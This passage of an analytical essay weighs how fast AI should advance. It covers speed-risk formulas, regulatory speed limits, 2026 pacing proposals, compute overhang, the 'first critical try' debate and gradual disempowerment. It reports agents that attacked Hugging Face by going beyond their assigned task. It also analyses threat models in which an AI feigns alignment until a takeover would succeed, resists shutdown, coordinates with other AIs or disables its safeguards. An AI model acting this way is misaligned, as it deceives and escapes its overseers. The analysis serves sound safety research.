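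With the best policy, the dividing line moves. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where γ, which is above 1 here, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the values from their simulation, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5. Slowing down would then reduce the risk only if doubling the speed multiplied the yearly hazard by more than 32. Before the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the limit is still 1.

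The limit rises because faster progress prompts the planner to spend more on safety, and one year's safety spending covers everything that happens in that year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that only some precautions work this way. Testing a city's wastewater for new pathogens protects against ten risky experiments as well as against one, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They call the effect of speed on transition risk "ambiguous" even under the best policy, and expect that in other plausible models policy would not shift this effect in favour of faster progress. In their formula, stopping altogether is the safest choice if every risk comes from new technology, because people never face the dangers of technology levels they don't reach.

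Two of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. They assume that policy responds well, or eventually will, and that an acceleration speeds up every technology equally, including safety measures. They also give an example without the second assumption, in which safety improves with calendar time regardless of progress in other technology. Speeding up only the dangerous technology can then turn a future that people might survive into certain catastrophe. A proposal to slow AI capabilities while safety research continues applies the same reasoning in reverse.

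*The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper, finds that faster growth raises the yearly risk of extinction if AI is in charge and does nothing to reduce existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that such a world may be doomed at any speed, but that the people living in it would still prefer the disaster to come later.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post in a business newsletter, quotes a passage from that version about risks that grow more than in proportion to the speed of experimentation. When risks grow this way, the safest speed can be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk, which agrees with the formula for *v* above. *Strategy* goes much further and says that risk "is outrun", so caution belongs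 in steering and not in braking. But if the safest speed is finite, a society may already be exceeding it, and slowing down would then make it safer.

### A speed limit for a firm that knows more than its regulator

A company usually sets the pace of a new technology and tends to know more about the technology than any regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who introduced the distinction between learning by doing and learning by waiting, ask what rule a regulator should impose on such a company.

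In their model, a technology is either good or bad, and nobody can be sure at first which. In each period, the firm chooses how far to raise the technology's level, and it can never lower it. The firm is more willing than society to take risks because it bears only part of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or what it has learned.

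Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses only her own evidence to work out how far she would raise the level of the technology by each date, and forbids the firm to go higher. The firm may choose any level below that cap. The cap changes as evidence arrives, either because the technology has reached a higher level or because time has passed.

In a two-year example, society gains 1 a year from full use of the technology if it is good and loses 3 a year if it is bad, and there is an 80 percent chance that it is good. A year's trial at a tenth of full scale would show which it is. Society's expected gain over the two years is 0.4 if the firm goes to full scale at once, and 0.76 if the firm starts at a tenth and expands only if the result is good. A firm that bears only a third of the losses would prefer full scale at once, so the regulator caps the first year at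 a tenth.

If the firm knows no more than the regulator, it runs the trial and society's expected gain is 0.76. If only the firm knows whether the technology is good or bad, it runs the trial when the technology is good and stays out when it is bad, because even a small trial of a bad technology would lose it money. Society's expected gain then rises to 0.88, without the regulator having to find out what the firm knows.

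Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, where the worst case is taken over everything the firm might know and every preference in the range they allow. If the firm has no extra information, the regulator can do no better than steer the technology herself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The cap always gives at least that much, because a firm keener on risk than society is will hold back only when it has bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for, and society then benefits from its restraint too.

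The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, only one rule has that guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to replace it later, and it is this one. If a rule set the same cap but also paid the firm to reach it, for instance, the regulator would later want to withdraw the payment, because it encourages a firm with bad news to continue. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change will act on the rules it expects.

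The results still hold if people can use the time to make the technology less harmful, for example by writing laws or doing safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a bad technology can turn into a good one at a rate that does not increase with scale. The regulator then has a second reason to keep the cap low for a while.

However, the model has only one firm, and that firm cannot break the limit. A rival in a country that ignores the limit would change what it achieves. The regulator also has to know how informative her evidence is to work out her own best path. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

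In their model, harm depends on the level of the technology, not on how quickly the firm reached it. A firm that has stayed far below the cap for years may therefore jump straight to it. This is harmless if speed itself is not dangerous, but if the exponent is well above 1, a regulator would also need to limit the size of each increase.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

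### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement Clark reprinted. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

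The statement says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. It would not limit anything by itself, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and describes it as preparation for later coordination.

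The signatories want tools that apply to all frontier companies because a company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place in the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. In formal work on the race, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) similarly finds that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

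In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors, which could speed up progress further, and the attack on Hugging Face showed agents going well beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that behaved like this might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

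Amodei proposes three measures, and only some of them affect speed directly:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, including access to training. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would too.
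- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei expects that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, which he considers much harder.

The evaluators affect the pace only indirectly, mainly because rivals could trust each other's promises, which would make a joint limit easier to agree on.

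Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. This is an argument for spending more time near the present level, where researchers can study systems that are not yet critically dangerous. The argument would hold even if speed were not dangerous in itself, although his worry about AI that builds its successors suggests he thinks it is.

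Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but his version of pacing differs from Amodei's. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. That would limit public exposure to new capabilities without slowing their development. It would help against misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own internal testing.

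Some critics accept that the race is dangerous but don't trust the people who offer to slow it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he asks why the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A limit on all companies might well favor the one in front. This objection would have less force against a limit set by a public regulator.

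Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the slowdown an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given the newspaper some grounds for this charge, since he also wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Alberto concludes that the slowdown probably won't happen.

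Trump's reply makes sense for a government that counts losing the race as a disaster. In the example with an exponent of 2, suppose such a government puts the background hazard at 10 percent a year instead of 1 percent. Its best crossing then takes 2 years instead of 6.3. If the true hazard for humanity is still 1 percent, crossing in 2 years raises everyone's total risk from about 12 percent to about 20 percent.

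In November Amodei followed up with proposals for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully people build and test it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In the formula, he thinks developers can lower *k*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that developers can make the risk much worse by doing their work badly, but doubts that doing it well, with moderate caution, is enough to make superintelligence safe. He also objects that when Anthropic races in order to set a good example, it induces others to race. If Mowshowitz is right about how hard the problem is, an extra year or two may be far too little time.

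### Whether a pause stores up a jump

A pause may only postpone progress, which then happens all at once. While companies stop training larger models, chips may keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, and researchers may find ways to get more out of them. This creates a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that could support much stronger systems than anyone has yet built. When the pause ends, the first company to use that computing power makes an advance in one step that would otherwise have taken several.

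Suppose the largest affordable training run grows fourfold each year. After a two-year pause, the next run could be sixteen times as large as the last, with no models in between to study. Bostrom has this danger in mind when he warns about open-ended bans. OpenAI's 2023 essay on planning for AGI similarly argued that starting early is better because a shorter wait leaves less of an overhang and makes a slow takeoff more likely.

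Apart from the loss of intermediate systems to learn from, a compute overhang is dangerous only if moving faster makes the transition riskier. For the society that crosses at its best speed in 6.3 years, the transition carries a risk of about 3 percent over any three of those years. If the society instead pauses for two years and makes up all the lost ground in the third, it travels at three times the speed for a third of the time. Under the speed formula, this raises the risk over the three years to almost 9 percent if the exponent is 2, but leaves the transition's risk unchanged if the exponent is 1. People who oppose a pause because of the overhang therefore share the main premise of those who want to pace AI, and a speed limit meets their objection better than a full stop does.

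The jump would also be sixteenfold only if a pause had no effect on the supply of computing power. Companies buy chips largely because they expect to sell the resulting models, so they would probably buy fewer during a pause that they expected to last. If better chips account for a factor of 1.4 in the fourfold yearly growth and higher spending accounts for the rest, affordable computing power would only about double during a two-year pause in which spending stayed flat. Better algorithms would add to this, but researchers would find fewer of them if they could not run large experiments. But companies that expected a short pause might keep building data centres to be ready when it ended.

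People might also use the pause for safety work that lowers *k*. In the three-year example, that work would have to cut *k* by two-thirds during the first two years for the pause to break even on risk. With a smaller cut, the added risk would have to be offset by lower risk in the rest of the transition. A two-thirds cut is a lot to expect in two years, but the required cut is much smaller if society makes up only part of the delayed progress after the pause.

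The most direct way to prevent the jump is to limit the speed after the pause as well. A regulator could, for example, allow training runs to double in size each year, however many chips companies own. This works as long as everyone obeys, but obeying becomes harder over time. If the size companies can afford still grows fourfold each year, then after three years a company could train a model eight times as large as the rules allow, and a company or country that broke the rules would gain far more than in the first year. A speed limit meant to last many years therefore needs some control over the supply of chips, or inspectors who can tell what the chips are doing. The export restrictions that Amodei supports would slow the build-up in China, but American companies would keep adding chips.

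## The argument that one step must still go right first time

A speed limit leaves more time between one AI system and the next, but some system may still be the first that could kill or permanently overpower everyone. If that system has dangerous aims, nobody will be able to correct the mistake afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the "first critical try". His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, treats it as the central difficulty.

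Yudkowsky thinks people would work out how to make such a system safe, as they have with other hard problems, if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also accepts that they can learn a great deal from weaker systems first, but argues that they must learn enough to get the critical try right.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeat the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's online supplement, quoted in a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, developers must align an AI before it can kill them, and the alignment must carry over to conditions in which it can.

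The phrase "first critical try" covers three claims that are easy to run together:

- The logical version is that if people ever build systems that could do irreparable harm, one of those systems comes first, and a disastrous failure there is final.
- The empirical version is that an AI's behaviour changes at that step because its options change, so evidence from earlier steps may not apply.
- The strategic version is that an AI with bad aims may behave well on purpose until misbehaving would succeed.

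### What the logical version leaves open

The logical version is true however finely people divide the transition, since even a series of a thousand small steps has a first critical one. But it is also true of many safe activities. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of sipping from a new bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker won't get to learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that this hardly matters. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time, as when they landed on the Moon after practising under conditions that were similar enough and much less dangerous.

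The logical version therefore implies that a failure at the critical step would be a disaster rather than a setback. It includes no estimate of the risk at each step.

Much of the recent argument about the book concerns this point. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, writes that if AI progress is continuous, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". The alignment researcher Max Harms disagrees in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compares superintelligence to an asteroid spotted late. Earlier space missions help, but there is still only one chance to deflect it. People may learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, he adds, but they do not gain experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier replied in the discussion below Harms's essay that this was probably the main source of their disagreement.

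Harms and Collier seem to be counting different things. Harms counts attempts with a system that could take over, while Collier also counts attempts with weaker, related systems. Practice on the weaker systems could make the only attempt with the dangerous one much safer, though it would not allow a second attempt.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky complains that people misread him as saying that earlier experience teaches nothing. One of his examples is Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had flown other probes and knew the relevant physics. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on the ground had fully reproduced those conditions.

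A commenter replied that the disagreement must then be about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and that *Irretrievability* has no argument that would settle this for AI. That seems right. A lost probe shows that careful preparation can fail, but not how often. Another commenter pointed out that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins.

There may also be more than one critical step, since people who survive the first can go on to build something more powerful. A third commenter on the post noted that the risks then have to shrink fast enough. If the first step carries a 10 percent risk, the second 5 percent (a half of the first), the third 3.3 percent (a third of the first) and so on, the chance of surviving a hundred steps is about 59 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero as the steps continue. If each risk is half the one before, the chance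 of surviving every step never falls below 81 percent.

The obvious response is to stop before the critical step. Yudkowsky thinks it would not be enough for one developer to stop, because about two years after the leader became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. A weak, safe system would not stop them. He and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt with no exceptions.

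### Whether earlier lessons cover the critical step

Developers can't train an AI by letting it do lethal things and marking them as wrong, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the move between these conditions is a large change, because a more capable AI has more options in the world and probably more ways of thinking. Some problems may first appear after the move, and others that were fixed earlier may return. He expects many of these problems to appear together if capability rises quickly.

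All of this could happen without deceit. Harms notes that an AI that clearly could not take over may never think about doing so, because such thoughts would not help it get what it wants. The first AI to scheme seriously might then be the first one that could succeed. Harms thinks it is hard to say whether this will happen.

Yudkowsky also estimates how many problems will appear late. His example is an AI that deliberately looks better aligned than it is. If we know nothing else and assume this problem appears midway through the sequence, about half of the problems come after it. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still work at the critical step.

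Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI's good behaviour might lag behind its ability. In his view, many kinds of training teach an AI the same accurate and useful ways of thinking, which then work in fields where it had no training, but nothing pulls its goals towards the developers' goals with similar force. He therefore predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI becomes very capable far outside its training and its alignment fails to follow. His main precedent is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people became clever enough to invent condoms and have sex without conceiving.

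Soares imagines a company whose AI follows instructions in video games, lets certain characters switch it off and answers moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy, but then the AI takes the sharp left turn and starts to resist shutdown. Soares thinks such early successes are weak evidence that alignment is easy. He admits that people who doubt him now will therefore probably keep doubting him until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he can't yet specify them. Without such a threshold, good results from early steps are of little use to a planner who accepts his view.

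The fullest reply comes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try. He objects that Yudkowsky often slides from this to the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano thinks people can learn a lot that way, for three main reasons:

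- Developers don't need to carry good behaviour across one huge gap. They can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually rises, so each system is only a little beyond the last.
- AI will become useful for safety research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. By the time it can double the pace of AI research, it should also greatly speed up work on alignment.
- Researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. If they fail to solve it, the problems behind it make no difference, because everyone dies anyway. If they succeed, they can go on to study those problems.

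The last of these reasons assumes that the remaining problems become visible before the critical step. If some appear only at that step, solving deception won't have given anyone a chance to study them.

Christiano also prefers animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy, because developers shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail far beyond it. Steven Byrnes reviews this dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He writes that optimists argue a robust motive to obey will guide an AI in many new situations, while pessimists ask whether the AI has that motive. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy the AI has and how closely people supervise it.

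How much the empirical version matters can be put in a formula. Let *r* be the risk at the critical step if people learned nothing beforehand. Let *c* be the share of that risk whose causes already show up in weaker systems, and *e* the share of those causes that developers repair. The remaining risk is

r · (1 − c·e)

The table assumes that developers repair 90 percent of what they could have seen.

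| Share of the risk visible in weaker systems | Remaining risk if *r* is 20% | Remaining risk if *r* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.8% | 17% |
| 50% | 11% | 50% |
| None | 20% | 90% |

The logical version of the argument is true in all six cases. Under the empirical version, staging can reduce the risk only to r · (1 − c), even with perfect repair. This limit defeats the case for staging only if *c* is close to zero or the remaining risk is too large to accept. In the right-hand column, even a planner who can see half the danger in advance should not take the step based on those lessons.

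Developers may also fail to use the lessons. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. He concludes this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has much less effect on the scientific one.

### An AI that waits

Early evidence can be misleading as well as incomplete. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky compares testing a weak AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion. A patient thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion, so repayment doesn't show that the borrower is trustworthy.

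Suppose there is a probability *m* that an AI is such a thief, and that a thief gives itself away in any one trial with probability *s*. After *n* trials in which nothing goes wrong, the probability that it is a thief is

m(1 − s)ⁿ / (1 − m + m(1 − s)ⁿ)

If *m* is 20 percent and *s* is 1 percent, a hundred clean trials lower the probability to 8.4 percent, and three hundred lower it to 1.2 percent. If *s* is zero, the probability stays at 20 percent after any number of trials, so a safe step rules out nothing. In the hidden-threshold models, a safe step at least ruled out part of the range where the danger could lie.

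Christiano doubts that AIs will hide their abilities for long, since training selects against systems that don't do impressive things. But he agrees that, at some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training. His argument therefore better supports the claim that developers will see how capable an AI is than the claim that they will see whether its motives are bad.

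The value of *s* is unlikely to be exactly zero in every early system. In a comment quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Sam Marks suggests that AIs may try to deceive people before they are competent at it, which would give developers some chances to correct the problem. Researchers have begun to measure whether today's models can already tell a test from real use.

The risk of disaster depends heavily on when an AI with bad aims would act. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company's training method produces AIs that would try to take over, and that the company stops for good after a failed attempt. If such an AI tries as soon as it has a 5 percent chance of success, the total risk of disaster is 1 percent, and the chance of a failed attempt that serves as a warning is 19 percent. If it waits until its chance of success is 95 percent, the risk of disaster is 19 percent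 and the chance of a warning is 1 percent.

A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that an AI might attempt a takeover with a 10 percent chance of success if it expects more powerful AIs to come later. Capability staging requires frequent new models, so it could make waiting for better odds less attractive to an AI whose successors may not share its aims. But the same commenter adds that the warning from such an attempt would still leave the later situation, in which an AI could expect to win, unfamiliar.

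If the strategic version is fully true, and a patient AI leaves no trace in its behaviour, capability staging fails at its main purpose. Good behaviour at one level would be no evidence about motives at the next, and a long clean record could lead people to go faster. The holds could still be useful for research that does not rely on behaviour, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI as it works. Yudkowsky objects that finding murderous plans in a medium-strength AI would not tell anyone how to build a strong AI without them. Finding them would still give people a reason to stop.

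### Making the step less critical

Carlsmith treats the critical step as something people can partly control, rather than as a fixed feature of the transition. He defines a critical try as one where AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they would succeed if they tried to kill or disempower all humans. He distinguishes four kinds of this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What a takeover requires | Prospects for avoiding it |
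|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without other AIs' help | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs are able to act together and choose to | Harder, because people will probably need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
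| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage. He expects that some group of AIs will eventually have a coordination advantage if development continues unabated. Reaching that point would still be a critical step, but a disaster would require several AIs to go wrong instead of one.

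The benefit depends on how similar the AIs are. If a takeover needs three AIs and each has an independent 20 percent chance of joining in, the risk is 0.8 percent. If all three have the same flaw because developers trained them the same way, the risk is 20 percent. The AIs may also act at the same time without planning to, for example because a war gives each a better chance of seizing power.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky answers that a plan to have AIs restrain each other must itself work the first time. This is again the logical version of the argument, and it does not show that the plan is likely to fail. He argues separately that the plan is likely to fail because superintelligent AIs could agree to divide the gains among themselves and leave humanity out.

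Carlsmith adds in a footnote that there may be no exact first critical step. Each successive AI may have a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last. An early attempt would then probably fail, which would give people time to respond. But a society that waits for a clear boundary may already have taken several dangerous steps.

Another approach is to make more failures correctable. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that developers of early AGI make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them change course if they have built or released a misaligned model.

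Yudkowsky's example of the Viking 1 lander shows the limits of such a plan. NASA had designed the lander to receive software updates on Mars. In 1982, according to *Irretrievability*, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no further updates. Safeguards on an AI could be disabled too, so the critical step becomes the first one at which they could fail beyond repair. If the safeguards delay that step, developers can learn from more failures before it, but they also reach it with a more capable system.

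People might also lose control without any AI being able to seize it. A commenter on Carlsmith's post defines a critical try more broadly, as starting a process that people are unlikely to stop even if it goes badly, either because they can't or because they choose not to.

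## The argument that gradual AI transitions carry their own risks

A process that people can't or won't stop can be dangerous even if it contains no dangerous leap. Some researchers expect that a long series of small, individually harmless steps could leave people without control over their own societies, or leave those societies too fragile to survive a shock. Parts of this danger grow when the transition is slow. Because the danger comes from the steps combined, a reviewer could test each one honestly, pass them all and still miss the danger.

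### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have stayed tied to human interests partly through explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, but mainly because they could not run without human participation. AI could loosen that tie in all three.

Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages make up a smaller share of income, and firms have less reason to produce what ordinary people need. Culture has also depended on people to invent ideas and pass them on, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out. Once AI systems write and recommend stories and keep people company, harmful ideas can spread more easily. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government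 that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies and has automated its offices and police has much less reason to listen to its citizens.

None of this requires an AI that seeks power. It only requires that firms and governments that replace people outcompete those that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can rely on one system to correct another, for instance by voting for a government that protects jobs. They argue that the companies that gain from replacing people will spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which will help them grow and give them more to spend. The state and the culture, which might have restrained the economy, are also becoming less dependent on people.

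*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could gradually lose power within a single institution. Human deliberation is slow and expensive compared with an algorithm, so an institution that sees it as a bottleneck has good reason to remove it. If people can then no longer contest the institution's decisions, the loss becomes permanent.

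The process could start with individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI for cases where users come away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not really their own. If teams of people and AI have these problems but still outcompete people working alone, a growing share of important work may drift away from what people value.

A gradual transition can become irreversible at a step that looks safe. For example, a government might hand official decisions to AI in steps, each transferring 5 percent of the decisions officials still make, which is the most its review board allows. After each step, the board finds that the AI decides at least as well as the officials did. But officials might be able to take the work back only while they make at least half of all decisions, because below that too few of them understand how the parts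 fit together. After thirteen steps they still make 51.3 percent. The fourteenth looks to the board like the most cautious step so far, because it transfers only 2.6 percent of all decisions, about half as many as the first. But it lowers the officials' share to 48.8 percent, so they can no longer take the work back.

### Damage that builds up until a shock comes

People can gradually lose influence without a crisis, but *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual path that ends in one. The paper contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which a sudden event such as the creation of a misaligned superintelligence causes the catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who takes a true existential catastrophe to be a single decisive moment.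 The accumulative path also ends with a final shock, but the disruptions in the years before it explain most of the collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, hackers have taken over networks of household devices, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fakes. Governments watch their citizens closely, and few citizens trust them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, years of disinformation turn protests into riots, and governments with crises of their own can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, whereas in a healthier society the severe harm from the same attack might have lasted only a month.

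This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

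The example of a single hospital shows how small disruptions combine. Its generators can run for seven days, and the grid company needs three days to restore power after a major blackout. Nine AI systems gradually come into use in the grid, the fuel supply and the repair crews' schedules, and each makes the repair take 10 percent longer. Nine reviewers, each studying one system, all report a repair time of 3.3 days, well within the limit. With all nine systems in place, the repair takes 7.1 days, which is longer than the generators can run. Adding up the nine reported delays would give only 5.7 days, but the delays multiply. Every system works well on ordinary days, so nobody has a reason to check their combined effect on repairs.

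The staircase formula still holds in a case like this, but a planner has to estimate each step's risk in a world that the earlier steps have already changed. The nine reviewers estimated the risks for the world as it was before any of the steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that a gradual loss of control has no single agent and no defining event. Much of the work of managing it therefore comes after a model's release and concerns how society adopts AI and whether people who lose their jobs can still support themselves, which pre-release tests don't cover.

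Paul Christiano described versions of both endings in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI gets better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, while the things people care about, such as fewer actual crimes, lag behind. People correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to understand. In the second, training produces some AIs that seek influence and behave well because doing so gains them more influence. These AIs turn on people once society can no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

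Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act on the larger problem. This complicates the usual case for staging, which depends on repairing small failures. Each repair also removes a reason to worry, which is a problem if the remaining faults are of a different kind.

### The dangerous period after each change

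In September 1967 Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night. Moving lorries first and cars a year later would have been worse than having all traffic on the left or all of it on the right. Some transitions to AI may also have middle stages that are more dangerous than the beginning or the end, and a slow transition spends longer in them. This risk adds to the background hazard of any pause.

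The most detailed discussion of this comes from nuclear strategy. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on a series of expert workshops held for the RAND Corporation. Participants agreed that the riskiest time is immediately after AI enables a new capability, such as tracking an enemy's missile launchers or advising leaders on escalation. Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely during this "break-in period" but should become rarer as the technology improves. Eventually, an AI that makes fewer mistakes than people might make nuclear war less likely.

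A capability can be dangerous because it only partly works. Mobile missile launchers are hard to destroy even when the attacker knows where they are, because they can drive away while a warhead is in flight. In RAND's model, an attacker needs three large submarine-launched warheads with a flight time of ten minutes to be confident of hitting one launcher. One or two cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it. The launchers' owner doesn't know how good the other side's tracking is, and in a crisis might fire first for fear of losing them. Engineers could test every improvement in the tracking software and find no fault, because the danger comes from what the launchers' owner believes about the tracking.

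*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives a newer account of how people misjudge a new technology. At first, during a "hype period", they trust it more than it deserves and stop looking for errors. Later there may be a "trust gap", in which it works better than they think. Expectations match performance only after that. The order matters for systems such as nuclear early warning. In 1983 Soviet computers reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. An officer who had too much faith in a new AI system might not recognize such an error.

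Each new capability could start this cycle again. If people need two years to learn a system's limits and a new version comes out every four months, they are always still learning the limits of six versions at once.

Whether many small break-in periods are worse than one large one depends on how the danger changes with the size of the step. Suppose the break-in period after a single leap carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. If each of ten smaller steps carries a 1 percent risk, the total is almost the same, 9.6 percent. If each carries 3 percent, because operators have to learn a new system however small the improvement, the total is 26 percent. If each carries only 0.1 percent, because people cope easily with small changes, the total is 1 percent. A reviewer who compares each step's 3 percent risk with the leap's 10 percent may approve all ten steps, judging each one safer than the leap.

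The evidence for break-in periods in AI is mostly expert opinion. Horowitz says it is too early to test such claims, because militaries have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems. He also gives reasons to expect them to be careful, including their strict testing and reluctance to give up control of their most destructive weapons. In his view, states confident that their forces would survive a first strike have less reason to take chances with AI.

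Geist and Lohn suggest that developing these capabilities in peacetime would help, because states may then be able to keep improving them after they could first field them. That amounts to a hold before use. Whether states take the time depends on how threatened they feel. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) raises the question of whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

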